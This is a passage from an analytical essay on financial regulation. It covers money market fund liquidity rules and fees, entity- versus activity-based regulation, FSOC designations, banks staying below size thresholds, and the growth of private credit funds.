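Market commentary supports them. The asset manager BlackRock described the ratio as an "amber flashing light" for investors and wrote that the 30% line had in effect become the new form of breaking the buck. Goldman Sachs bought $1.4 billion of assets from one of its own funds and $391 million from another, and Bank of New York Mellon bought almost $2.2 billion from one of its funds. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, both sponsors made the purchases to keep their funds above 30%, not to protect the share price.

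Only one fund fell below the threshold. It imposed neither a fee nor a gate, but investors kept leaving, and in July it decided to close. The threshold therefore did harm even though no fund used the powers attached to it. The SEC had required funds to hold cash for emergencies, but the threshold made it dangerous for them to spend that cash.

It is less clear that the threshold made the whole run much bigger. Li and colleagues compare funds with one another, and investors who left a fund near the threshold might have left anyway a few days later. Investors had withdrawn about the same share of money in 2008, when there were no gates. But the 2008 run came just after a large fund lost money on Lehman, whereas investors in March 2020 were reacting to fears about what the pandemic might do. The floating price seems neither to have stopped the run nor to have caused it, since outflows were not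 significantly linked to a fund's share price.

The Federal Reserve ended this run much as it had ended the last one. From 23 March it lent banks money to buy assets from the funds, and took those assets as its only security. Regulators also ensured that the purchases had almost no effect on the banks' capital ratios. Over the next two weeks, daily flows at institutional prime funds improved by about 1.5 percentage points on average. Similar offshore dollar funds, which could not use the lending programme, recovered more slowly.

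### The reform of 2023

In July 2023 the SEC abolished the gates, again by three votes to two (Carroll, Cohen and Roberson (2023), in *The SEC’s Money Market Fund Reforms*). It now accepted that they "may not be an effective tool" against heavy withdrawals (quoted by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023)). A fund can still suspend withdrawals if it is closing down for good. The SEC also stopped tying fees to a fund's liquid assets, and raised the minimum share of assets that a fund must be able to turn into cash to 25% within a day and 50% within a week.

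The SEC still wanted departing investors to pay the cost of their withdrawals. It had first proposed swing pricing, under which a fund lowers its share price on days of heavy withdrawals, so that anyone leaving gets slightly less. The final rule replaced this with a mandatory fee for institutional prime and tax-exempt funds. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said a fee had many of the same benefits with fewer operational burdens, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC overhauls money-market fund rules to thwart rapid outflows*.

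A fund must charge the fee on any day when net withdrawals exceed 5% of its assets, unless meeting them costs less than 0.01% of the amount withdrawn (K&L Gates, *A Deep Dive into Money Market Fund Liquidity Fees*, 2023). Suppose investors withdraw $8 from a $100 fund in one day, and the fund loses 4 cents by selling assets at poor prices to raise the money. The investors who withdrew pay the 4 cents, or 0.5% of their withdrawal, and those who stay lose nothing.

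The 5% trigger is another threshold, and an investor who expects redemptions to exceed it tomorrow can still avoid the fee by withdrawing today. Commissioner Mark Uyeda thought the SEC was about to repeat its old errors. The 2014 commission had also been sure it had dealt with the danger of early withdrawals, and Uyeda (2023) called that confidence "misplaced".

But an investor now gains less by withdrawing early than she would have in 2020. She could then see from published figures how close a fund was to the threshold, and if the fund crossed it, she might have to pay a 2% fee or wait two weeks for her money. Now the trigger depends on what other investors do that same day, and if it is reached, she pays only what her withdrawal costs the fund. The new rule should therefore cause fewer early withdrawals than the old one, though no run has tested it yet.

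### The industry's case

The industry's trade body, the Investment Company Institute (ICI), argues that the reform damaged the funds it was supposed to strengthen. ICI's *Sold Under False Pretenses* says the 2023 rules drove $309 billion out of institutional prime funds, mostly from funds closed to the public. Those closed funds had held $356 billion, of which $236 billion moved into government funds, $15 billion left money market funds altogether, and $102 billion stayed. PLANADVISER, a trade publication, quotes ICI as finding "significant consolidation and reduced competition" among the remaining funds.

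ICI puts much of the blame on the cost of administering the fee. A fund must be able to estimate, on the day, what it would cost to sell its holdings, and it must build and test the systems for this even if it never charges the fee. This fits Kane's point that firms weigh the cost of escape against its benefits. For a manager who already ran a government fund, escape meant little more than converting a second fund into another government fund.

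A regulator worried about runs might reasonably see a smaller prime sector as a success. The government had rescued prime funds twice in twelve years, and both times the investors who left early had pushed costs onto those who stayed. If a fund stops being attractive once investors must pay for their own exit, part of its attraction was that others had been paying. ICI's $309 billion also includes all the money that left, whatever the reason. Neither point answers the objection to the spending on systems, which makes nobody safer if the fee never applies.

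Some money would have moved to government funds without any new rules. In the SEC staff study *Charting the Course*, Hiltgen (2024) found that prime and tax-exempt funds together had shrunk by 30% since the peak of the 2008 crisis. Hiltgen attributed this partly to the crises, because frightened investors prefer government debt. Over two decades the industry had grown from $2.2 trillion to $6.2 trillion, and government funds accounted for the growth.

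Comparing institutional and retail prime funds gives a better idea of the fee's effect. ICI's *Money Market Fund Assets Continue to Rise in August* (2026) reports that institutional prime funds held $248 billion on 12 August 2026, about 3% of all American money market fund assets. Retail prime funds, which are exempt from the mandatory fee, held $992 billion. Both own the same kinds of debt, so a general dislike of lending to banks and companies can't explain why the retail funds are four times as large. Some of the gap may reflect greater caution among institutions, which are quicker to run than households.

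By 2 December 2026 money market funds held $8.08 trillion, of which $6.69 trillion was in government funds (EconoTimes' *Money Market Fund Assets Rise $96.74 Billion to $8.08 Trillion* (2026)). The funds were still as popular after three reforms, but the reforms had turned most of them into funds that lend to the government or against its debt.

### Europe and Britain

A European Union regulation that came into force in 2018 set a similar 30% minimum for funds with a stable price. If a fund's weekly liquid assets fell below that level, its board had to consider fees and gates. Funds with a variable price had to hold only 15%, and falling below that minimum did not require their boards to consider either measure.

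In March 2020, the EU's main type of stable-price fund lost 12% of its assets across all currencies, and the dollar funds of that type lost 27%. No EU fund imposed a fee or a gate. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) cites this as evidence that the rules worked, and gives the example of a fund that lost 45% of its assets but kept its weekly liquid assets at 30% or more.

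That example can also support the opposite reading. Suppose the fund began with $50 of weekly liquid assets out of $100, the average for its type. After paying out $45, it had to keep $16.50 in weekly liquid assets to stay at 30% of the remaining $55. It could therefore spend only $33.50 of them and had to raise the other $11.50 by selling less liquid debt or waiting for it to fall due. In that case, the fund was protecting its buffer when it might have used it. The Commission concedes that funds may have had to sell less liquid assets to maintain their buffers, which moved the funds' true value away from the stable price, and that central banks' support for the commercial paper market helped them.

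In May 2026 the European Commission loosened the link between a fund's buffer and fees or gates without changing the law. Its *Commission Notice on the interpretation and implementation of certain legal provisions* (2026) explains that a fund whose buffer is below 30% does not have to impose either. The fund's board must assess the situation in writing and make rebuilding the buffer a priority, but it may decide to take no other immediate action. Stricter rules still apply below 10%.

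The Commission also set benchmarks of 40% for stable-price funds and 20% for the others. It based them on how much a fund would need to survive withdrawals on the scale of March 2020 without selling other assets. It left them non-binding because funds differ so much. When British pension funds suddenly needed cash in September 2022, the typical stable-price sterling fund lost 9% to withdrawals in a week, but the worst-hit 1% lost nearly 37%. Most managers will need to do little to meet the benchmarks, since stable-price funds had held 54% on average since 2020.

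Britain began with a stricter plan. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed to raise the weekly minimum to 50% for every fund and to end the link with fees and gates. Nearly all respondents to the consultation supported ending the link, but a large majority questioned the 50% minimum. In June 2026 the FCA announced that it would keep the old legal minimums and set expectations of 40% and 20% in guidance, the same figures as the Commission's. It cited new modelling, including a Bank of England exercise in which withdrawals were in some scenarios smaller than in past crises. The government planned to introduce the legislation by the end of 2026.

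The sterling fund sector is worth about £300 billion (Reuters' *UK to tighten money market fund rules by end of year* (2026)), but funds based in the EU hold roughly 90% of it (Mondaq's *UK MMFs In Focus* (2026)). A British minimum of 50% would have applied directly to only about £30 billion, and a manager could have avoided it by running the same fund from Ireland or Luxembourg. Britain could prevent that by attaching conditions to foreign funds' access to its investors, but in May 2026 it planned to extend their temporary permission to sell there and put off deciding on conditions.

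## Regulating firms or regulating activities: the debate since 2009

Britain's proposed 50% minimum would have bound funds based in Britain but not the same funds run from Dublin. After the 2008 crisis, many economists and officials proposed, as a general solution to such gaps, basing rules on what firms do instead of what they are.

An entity-based rule applies to a firm because of what the firm is, for example a licensed bank, a company above a certain size or one on an official list. An activity-based rule applies to anyone who carries out a given activity. Bank capital requirements are entity-based. The American rule that mortgage lenders must check whether borrowers can afford their loans, in force since 2014, is activity-based because it covers both banks and other lenders.

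The history so far makes a good case for activity-based rules. If one capital rule had covered everyone who funded company loans with short-term debt, banks would have saved nothing by moving those loans into conduits. An article from the eGrow Foundation argues that firms that provide the same service and create the same risks should face the same rules. That would also be fairer to banks.

### What each kind of rule misses

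A diagram from the IMF (2014) shows that regulating kinds of firm and regulating kinds of activity both leave a gap. A rule that covers only banks misses lending that moves to finance companies, which a rule on lending would still cover. But if banks replace lending with another activity that serves the same purpose, the rule on lending misses it, while a rule covering everything a bank does would still apply.

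Both kinds of movement happened before 2007. A rule on guarantees of commercial paper that applied to every type of firm would have covered the conduits, but not the swaps that AIG sold to European banks, which involved no commercial paper.

Rules that depend on a licence also have a weakness in that a firm may be able to change its licence without changing its business. In March 2007 Countrywide, the largest American mortgage lender, changed its licence but kept the same loans and borrowers. It owned a national bank, so the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised the bank and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. Countrywide converted the bank into a savings institution, and the Office of Thrift Supervision, which also oversaw AIG, took over supervision of both.

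Fees from the institutions it supervised funded the thrift office, so the office gained from attracting a lender as large as Countrywide. Countrywide also had an innocent reason to switch, since the office specialised in housing finance. Softer supervision cannot have caused most of Countrywide's losses, because the company had made most of its bad loans before the switch. Within a year it had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. The episode matters mainly because a very large lender could replace its supervisors in a few months without changing its business. Congress removed that option in the Dodd-Frank Act by abolishing the thrift office, though American banks can still choose between state and federal charters.

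### Why banks need rules for the whole firm

Governments still regulate banks as firms, even if activity-based rules are much harder to escape. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, explain why in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*. They classify a rule by what the regulator measures. An activity-based rule refers to a single activity, whereas an entity-based rule refers to several parts of a firm's balance sheet at once.

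Three hypothetical firms show why a rule on a single activity can fail to distinguish a risky firm from safer ones. The first has $100 of five-year loans funded with five-year bonds. The second has the same loans but borrows the money overnight. The third also borrows overnight but holds Treasury bills. Only the second is in serious danger of a run. A rule on lending would treat it like the first firm, and a rule on overnight borrowing would treat it like the third. To single it out, the regulator has to compare the firm's assets with its liabilities.

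Leverage raises the same difficulty, because it is the ratio of a firm's assets to its capital. Borio and colleagues therefore put entity-based rules at the centre of financial regulation. They think activity-based rules work better when an activity can break down while the firms doing it stay solvent, and when a regulator can make it safer without considering the rest of the firm. For example, a computer fault can stop a payment system, and a regulator can set standards for the system's reliability without knowing what else its operator owns. The two kinds of rule can also reinforce each other, as when a country limits the size of mortgages and makes banks hold capital against them.

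This classification does not settle which firms must obey a rule. Borio and colleagues count a cap on mortgages as a share of the home's price as activity-based because it refers only to mortgage lending. But they note that such caps may in practice apply only to banks, which lets borrowers turn to other lenders. What a rule measures and which firms it covers are separate choices, though much of the debate treats them as one. A rule based on the whole balance sheet could still apply to every firm that funds long-term loans with short-term debt, with or without a bank licence, and such a rule would have covered the conduits.

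Official bodies have added to the confusion between the two approaches. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, describes its approach to investment funds as activity-based. Borio and colleagues point out that its main tools, minimum liquidity and limits on leverage, apply to each fund's balance sheet, much as bank rules do. They also object that these tools are meant to protect each fund's own investors rather than the financial system as a whole. In a panic, funds hoard cash to meet their requirements, which worsens the market for all of them, as happened in March 2020 when funds neared the 30% liquidity threshold.

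The fairness argument is also weaker than it looks. If one technology company handles most of a country's payments, a breakdown there would do far more harm than a breakdown at a small rival. A regulator concerned with the whole system should then set stricter standards for the larger company, even though both do the same thing. Borio and colleagues would go further and have such companies put their financial business in a separate subsidiary, which regulators could supervise as a firm. *Fintech regulation* (2021), also from the Bank for International Settlements, likewise finds a strong case for more entity-based rules.

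### Deciding when two activities are the same

An activity-based rule works only if someone can say when two transactions count as the same activity. Lawyers often decide this by looking at a transaction's economic purpose and ignoring its label. Chiu, in *Transcending Regulatory Fragmentation and the Construction of an Economy-Society Discourse*, gives a British case from 2010. A few individuals had taken money from wealthy contacts and guaranteed to return it with interest. The regulator, the Financial Services Authority, treated this as taking deposits without permission, and the business had to stop. In 1979, the US Justice Department had instead relied on the legal form of money market fund shares and let the funds continue operating.

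Whether two activities count as the same depends on how broadly they are described. Described broadly, repo and deposits do the same job, since both give a bank short-term money from people who want it kept safe, and that suggests similar rules. Described more narrowly, they differ because the repo lender has a bond as collateral and the depositor has none, so an industry lawyer can say the comparison is misleading. Chiu expects lobbying to push regulators towards the narrower description and towards rules that change little. The European Union's 2015 regulation on repo and similar transactions mostly required firms to disclose them.

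Regulators can also apply bank rules too widely. The EU extended bank-style pay rules to the managers of hedge funds and private equity funds. Chiu doubts that the rules belong there, because these managers negotiate with professional clients and don't have a bank's large retail business. But she thinks the EU closed a real gap when it limited how much a bank may lend to shadow banks, which it defined broadly.

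Her deeper complaint is that once regulators work out what a market is for, they tend to accept that it should exist. Analysts can show that securitisation helps banks make more mortgage loans without asking whether more mortgage debt is a good thing. A functional test also doesn't help if the authorities choose not to apply it. Before 2008 the British regulator pursued odd investment schemes sold to the public but largely left alone the wholesale markets, where much of the risky innovation happened.

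Chiu would use functional analysis to map and monitor markets, and leave the choice of rules to open debate. Gustavo Pessoa makes a similar proposal in *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He wants supervisors to collect data on repo, collateral and credit lines across all kinds of firm, and to share the data before a crisis, but he does not want to regulate every fund like a bank. This seems sensible, and the missing data on lending between dealers in 2008 show the need for it. But some authority must also have the power to act on the data.

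### Naming dangerous firms

In the United States that power belongs partly to the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which the Dodd-Frank Act created in 2010. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its voting members are mostly the heads of the federal financial regulators. Its main tool, designation, is entity-based. By a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, the council can put a non-bank under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter standards.

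FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for placing a nonbank under supervision. The council must find that the company's financial distress could threaten the country's financial stability, or that its activities could, because of their nature, size, concentration, mix or links with other firms. These grounds suit a company like AIG, which combined ordinary insurance with a very large business in credit default swaps. An insurance supervisor looking at the policies, or a bank supervisor looking at the loans the swaps covered, would have seen only part of the danger.

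The council has designated four companies in this way, and all of them have since left the list.

| Company | Designated | Released | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote, after the company had shrunk |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after it had sold most of its business |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote, with no comparable shrinking |
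| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

GE Capital, the finance arm of the industrial company General Electric, changed the most. It had relied heavily on commercial paper and had needed federal guarantees to borrow in 2008. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. By the time the council released it, GE Capital had shed more than half its assets, sharply cut its short-term borrowing and given up its American banks.

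The company became less dangerous, so this was not regulatory arbitrage. It is probably the best result that designation produced, though General Electric also said finance companies that borrowed in the markets could no longer earn acceptable returns. The lending continued under new owners. Wells Fargo bought a large part of it, which brought those loans under bank rules. A Canadian public pension fund bought Antares, which lent to mid-sized companies owned by private equity firms, and that lending stayed outside bank rules.

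MetLife instead challenged its designation in court. In March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, overturned the designation in *MetLife v. FSOC*. She found that the council had departed from its own 2012 guidance without explaining why. The guidance called for assessing how vulnerable a company was to distress, but the council had assumed that MetLife was in distress and assessed the consequences. She also held that the council should have considered what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, but dropped the appeal in 2018 under a new administration.

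If the council may assume distress without assessing how vulnerable a company is, it can designate almost any large company, because the collapse of any large company does damage. Stricter supervision of a company that is unlikely to fail would bring costs and little benefit. But estimates of how likely a company is to fail are least reliable when they are most needed. In 2007 AIG's own supervisor judged the risk of its super senior swaps to be low, so a council that followed Collyer's reasoning that year might well not have designated AIG.

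### Guidance that changes with the government

The council rewrote its guidance in 2019 and adopted much of the court's reasoning. Before designating a company, it would weigh the costs against the benefits and estimate how likely the company was to get into financial trouble. It would also first ask existing regulators to deal with a risky activity across the market, and would consider single firms only if that failed. In November 2023, under the next administration, the council dropped all three commitments. According to Venable's *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023), the decision to drop the cost-benefit analysis might become an issue in future lawsuits. The council designated no companies under the new guidance while that administration lasted.

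In March 2026 the council issued a proposal that would largely restore the 2019 framework, according to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026). American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and associations of fund managers, had asked the Treasury the previous summer to repeal the 2023 guidance. The proposal would also raise the bar for what counts as a threat. In 2023 the council had set it at events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. The proposal would require harm great enough to inflict "severe damage" on the broader economy.

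Some of the proposal is new. The council would count rules that hold back economic growth as a possible risk to financial stability, which would give it a reason to recommend looser regulation as well as tighter. It would also tell a company under review how to avoid designation. GE Capital worked out for itself how to get off the list, and telling other firms clearly beforehand what to change might persuade them to reduce their risks without a court case.

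The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) shows that the council was still working on the final version in July. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), which covers the next reported meeting, on 29 September, mentions votes only on the budget and the minutes.

Starting from activities poses a serious problem in the United States because the council cannot make activity-based rules and can only recommend them to its member agencies. Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk* found only one such recommendation, in 2012, when the council pressed the SEC to reform money market funds. The SEC adopted a reform in 2014, so a recommendation can work. The 2026 proposal would let the council write to an agency and ask for a written reply by a set date, but the agency could still reply that it planned to do very little.

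The council defends the proposal by arguing that the agencies know their own markets better, and that a rule for a whole market doesn't put one named company at a disadvantage. Both points are fair, but the council has real power over single firms and hardly any over activities, so the proposal would make it try the weaker method first. If the agencies do nothing and the council then finds designation too slow or too hard to defend, the risk remains.

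### The international list of insurers

Three of the four designated companies were insurers, so insurers had a particular interest in the debate. Ordinary insurance, which does not include AIG's swaps and securities lending, is not very prone to runs. The Congressional Research Service explains that claims often depend on events such as storms, which have little to do with financial markets, so a fall in share prices doesn't make everybody claim at once.

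International regulators also tried listing individual firms. In July 2013 the Financial Stability Board named nine insurers as globally important, including AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial. In November 2019 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors adopted the Holistic Framework, under which supervisors look for dangerous activities and exposures across the whole industry. The Board suspended its list at the start of 2020 and ended it in December 2022.

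Supervisors who monitor the whole sector can detect a problem that they would miss by watching only a list of firms. If fifty mid-sized insurers all own the same hard-to-sell bonds and all need cash in the same week, the result may be as bad as the failure of one very large insurer, although none of the fifty would be on the list. The industry no longer has a fixed group of companies that face tougher standards because they are on the list. Supervisors still collect data on the largest insurers individually, so the new system combines both approaches, much as Borio and colleagues recommend.

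### What banks do near a size limit

A council that names companies one at a time has to defend each decision. Legislators can avoid this by setting a numerical threshold that applies automatically, but then firms know exactly where it is. The Dodd-Frank Act set two important thresholds for banks. At $10 billion in assets, a bank had to run annual stress tests, accept a cap on its debit-card fees and submit to supervision by the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. At $50 billion, it also faced tougher capital and liquidity requirements and had to plan for its own orderly failure.

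Banks grew more cautious near the lower threshold after the Act. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Federal Reserve's blog, counted how many banks with just under $10 billion in assets went on to exceed that amount for four quarters in a row. Before the Act, 25 of 167 did (about 15%), compared with 16 of 217 (about 7%) afterwards. At the earlier rate, roughly 32 of the later group would have crossed, about 16 more than did. The difference is statistically significant, but the number of banks is small.

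In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) used the same behaviour to estimate what the rules cost. They examined quarterly data from 2001 to 2019 on the assets of American banks with more than $1 billion. After the Act, an unusually large number of banks had assets just below $10 billion and $50 billion, a pattern known as bunching. There was no such bunching before the Act, and none at $20 billion or $40 billion afterwards, so banks were not simply aiming for round numbers.

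Their reasoning starts from a bank that cannot decide whether to cross. If it stays small, it gives up some profitable business. If it grows, it pays the cost of the extra rules. Because it is undecided, the two must be equal, so the profit it gives up by staying small measures the cost of the rules. In their model this comes to

*cost as a share of profit = 1 − (1 + x) × e^(−x)*

where *x* is the natural logarithm of the bank's preferred size divided by the threshold. Take a bank that would choose to have $11 billion of assets if there were no rule. Its preferred size is 1.1 times the threshold, so *x* is about 0.095, and staying at $10 billion costs it about 0.43% of its profit. The loss is small because the last billion was the least profitable. To attract more deposits the bank has to pay higher rates, so it earns little on its final stretch of growth.

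From the amount of bunching below each threshold, Alvero and colleagues estimate that crossing $10 billion in assets costs a bank 0.41% of its annual profit, and that crossing $50 billion costs a further 0.11%. The same formula implies that, without the rules, a bank indifferent between crossing and staying below would have chosen to hold almost $11 billion at the lower threshold and about $52.4 billion at the upper one. Banks that wanted to be much larger than that crossed. For a bank with $50 billion, both sets of rules together cost about $4.16 million a year, or the pay of some 52 compliance officers.

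These figures are far below what banks reported in surveys, though banks lobbying for relief had a reason to exaggerate. But the estimate may be too low. The model assumes a bank can choose its best size afresh, whereas the average bank in the data was growing by nearly 8% a year. A growing bank that wants to stay under $10 billion has to give up more business every year. It may decide to cross the threshold even if the rules are expensive, and the model would then underestimate their cost. The upper estimate also depends on the few American banks near $50 billion.

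Even so, the formula implies that a small cost can have a large effect on a bank's size, whatever the exact numbers. A rule that costs a bank less than half a percent of its profit can lead it to stay almost a tenth smaller than it would like. Heavy bunching below a threshold therefore strongly suggests that firms have noticed the rule, but it is weak evidence that the rule is a heavy burden.

Banks can also respond to a size threshold by growing quickly past it. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that banks approaching $10 billion slowed their growth, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, and then sped up as they crossed, mainly by buying other banks. This makes sense if much of the cost of crossing is fixed. A bank that grows from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion takes on all the new obligations for very little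 extra business, whereas one that buys a $3 billion rival can spread the cost over a much larger bank.

A threshold meant to regulate large banks more heavily can encourage mergers that make banks larger. In simulations by Alvero and colleagues, the market share of banks above $50 billion rose after the Act, partly because medium-sized banks limited their own growth and partly because fewer small banks opened. They caution that their model does not cover risk-taking by the largest banks, so it cannot show whether this made the system more dangerous.

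Banks also respond to much lower thresholds. American banks with more than $500 million of assets must have an audit, and Vijayaraghavan and Wu (2021), in *Bank Audit, Regulatory Costs and Strategic Growth*, found that banks near that size slowed their growth. Banks with higher borrowing costs slowed less. One likely reason is that an audit reassures lenders, which helps a bank with expensive debt and partly offsets the cost of the audit.

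### The higher thresholds of 2018

In May 2018 Congress raised the main threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, though the Federal Reserve could still apply some of the rules to banks with at least $100 billion. Banks with between $10 billion and $250 billion no longer had to run their own annual stress tests. The cap on card fees and the consumer bureau's supervision still began at $10 billion.

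Alvero and colleagues report that bunching at the old thresholds then decreased significantly, and their estimate of the cost fell with it. The bunching had appeared with the rules and faded when Congress relaxed them, so the rules almost certainly caused it. However, the study's data end in 2019 and cover less than two years of the new regime.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed a drawback of the higher threshold. The bank had about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022, $41 billion below the level at which Congress wanted the full set of stricter rules to begin. Under the earlier regime, it would have faced a liquidity requirement that no longer applied to it. That requirement might not have saved it, because depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, and no ordinary liquidity rule assumes a run that fast. But the authorities judged that its failure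 threatened the whole banking system, so they guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit.

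## Lending by non-banks and the growth of private credit since 2010

In 2018 Congress loosened only some of the rules that had made bank lending more expensive since the crisis. None of these rules applied to lenders without a bank licence. Basel III required banks to hold more capital and added the leverage ratio and the liquidity rule. Large American banks had to show in annual stress tests that they could survive a severe recession, and in 2013 supervisors told banks to be more careful about lending to companies that already had a lot of debt.

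Non-banks have taken a growing share of lending since 2010, but the totals can't show why. The best evidence comes from studies that compare banks a rule affected heavily with banks it barely affected.

### Mortgages

In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) studied American home loans, where the non-bank share of new lending nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. They examined four changes that made mortgages more burdensome for banks. Capital requirements rose, and Basel III made it expensive for banks to own mortgage servicing rights, which pay the owner a fee for collecting borrowers' payments. Banks also faced lawsuits over their earlier mortgages. Finally, Congress closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, and the institutions it had supervised came under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

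Each change affected some local markets more than others, depending on which banks operated there. Buchak and colleagues compared how lending changed in the most affected markets and elsewhere. Banks cut lending more where the rules constrained them more, and non-banks filled part of the gap.

"Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks" separates the effects of regulation and technology by comparing "fintech" non-banks, which handle applications online, with conventional ones. Neither kind is subject to bank rules, so regulation can't explain why one grew faster than the other. Fintech lenders charged 14 to 16 basis points more, apparently because borrowers would pay for a better service. In the paper's model of the whole market, regulation accounts for roughly 60% of the growth of non-bank lending and technology for roughly 30%.

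The comparisons between local markets are stronger evidence than the 60% figure, which depends on how the model represents borrowers and lenders. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* reports that an earlier draft put the shares at up to 55% and 35%. In later work, Buchak and colleagues found that quantitative easing, the Federal Reserve's large bond purchases, affected mortgage lending much more than changes in capital requirements did.

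As the business of making these mortgages left the banks, much of the risk of default went to the federal government rather than to private investors. The fintech lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that guarantee standard American mortgages and have been under federal control since 2008.

### Syndicated loans

In a syndicated loan, a bank arranges a large loan to a company and several lenders share it. Lenders can sell their shares later, so a bank that is short of capital can reduce its lending without turning the customer away. Irani, Iyer and colleagues tracked these shares in *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (2021), using a register that American bank supervisors keep.

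Suppose two banks each own a tenth of the same loan, and only the bank with less capital sells. Doubts about the borrower can't explain the difference, because both banks have the same borrower. Irani and colleagues compared lenders in the same loan at the same date throughout the register. They also used features of the American version of Basel III that banks had not expected, so banks could not have adjusted their lending in advance.

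Banks with less capital kept less of their loans, and non-banks took over what the banks gave up. The effect was stronger for loans with higher capital requirements and when capital was scarce. This is good evidence that capital rules moved some company loans out of banks. However, the evidence covers loans that banks had arranged, while a private credit fund usually makes the loan itself.

Irani and colleagues also found that, during the 2008 crisis, such loans were less likely to be renewed and had more volatile prices if they belonged to non-banks with fragile funding. The risk therefore depended on how the new owner had funded the loan.

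### The leveraged-lending guidance of 2013

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt. In March 2013 the three main federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, issued guidance on this lending. They warned that debt above six times a company's yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) would raise concerns in most industries. The guidance was not a binding rule, and banks at first changed little. In late 2014 supervisors clarified their expectations by publishing answers to banks' questions.

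Kim, Plosser and Santos, in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after those clarifications. A general decline in banks' willingness to make risky loans would probably have begun before the supervisors' notice, so the guidance is the likely cause.

The lending moved to non-banks. Their volume of leveraged loans nearly doubled from before the guidance, according to Mondaq's law-firm summary, *Federal Reserve Bank Report Examines the Effects of US Leveraged Lending Guidance*. They made more loans but not larger ones, which suggests that they could not fully replace the banks. Kim and colleagues did not find that non-banks had laxer lending policies than banks.

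Kim and colleagues found that non-banks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the lending they had taken over. If a bank stops making a $100 loan and lends $65 to the non-bank that now makes it, the bank's leveraged lending falls by $100, but $65 of its money still depends on the same borrower. Kim and colleagues conclude that the guidance reduced banks' leveraged lending, but it is less clear whether it achieved its wider purpose.

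In December 2025 the OCC and the FDIC withdrew the guidance, arguing that it had been too restrictive and had pushed leveraged lending to non-banks. If the guidance was still constraining banks, they should now regain some of that business. But it would be hard to attribute such a gain to the withdrawal alone, because American regulators were relaxing capital rules for large banks at about the same time.

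### How a private credit fund works

Many of the non-banks that now lend to companies are private credit funds. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) defines private credit narrowly, as direct lending by non-banks to medium-sized companies on terms the two sides negotiate. Its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) explains how the funds raise and lend their money.

1. An asset manager collects promises of money from pension funds, insurers and other large investors. They commit it for the life of the fund and usually can't withdraw early.
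2. The manager negotiates a loan with a company, often one that a private equity firm owns.
3. A bank advances the cash through a subscription line, a short-term loan secured on the money that investors have promised but not yet paid.
4. The manager calls in some of the promised money and repays the bank.
5. To lend more, the manager may put a group of loans into a separate vehicle and borrow against them from a bank. Investors' money typically covers the first 30% to 40% of losses in such a vehicle.

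Borrowing raises the investors' return and their risk. Suppose a vehicle owns $100 of loans that pay 10% interest, funded by $35 from investors and $65 from a bank that charges 6.5%. The vehicle pays the bank about $4.23 in interest, which leaves the investors $5.77, a 16.5% return on their $35. But if the loans lose 5% of their value, the investors bear the whole $5 loss, which is about 14% of their investment.

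Investors who have locked up their money can't run on the fund, which makes it much safer than a conduit funded with 30-day paper. But a bank that lends to the fund may require some repayment early, because the loan limit usually depends on a borrowing base, the value of the loans that the bank accepts as collateral after haircuts. If the bank lends 65% of a $100 pool and later accepts the pool at only $90, the limit falls to $58.50, and the borrower has to repay $6.50 or supply more collateral. The effect is like a rise in repo haircuts, though usually slower, because nobody reprices the loans every day.

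### Funds for households and money from life insurers

Some private credit funds don't lock up their investors' money. In the United States, households can buy shares in business development companies (BDCs), funds that lend to small and medium-sized businesses. Some BDCs trade on an exchange, so investors can leave by selling their shares to someone else, without taking money out of the fund. Others, called semi-liquid, periodically buy back shares up to a limit, often 5% of the fund's value each quarter. In the euro area, about a fifth of private credit funds are open-ended, and three quarters of those allow withdrawals at least monthly.

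Life insurers are well suited to investing in private credit because much of what they owe is not due for many years. Private equity firms have therefore bought insurers or formed partnerships with them. American insurers with private equity backing had nearly $900 billion of liabilities in the FSB's latest figures, up from $67 billion in 2012. They sold 35% of new US annuities in 2023. A private equity firm that owns an insurer can invest policyholders' money in loans that it arranges itself.

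The arrangement also creates new opportunities for arbitrage. An insurer's capital requirement often depends on the credit ratings of its assets, and a private credit manager can get a rating that nobody outside the deal sees. The FSB notes reports of inflated ratings from smaller agencies. It also points to offshore reinsurance, where an insurer passes its obligations to a company in another country. Insurers backed by private equity held about 27% of their portfolios in structured securities at the end of 2024, compared with about 12% at other large insurers.

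### How much capital the bank saves

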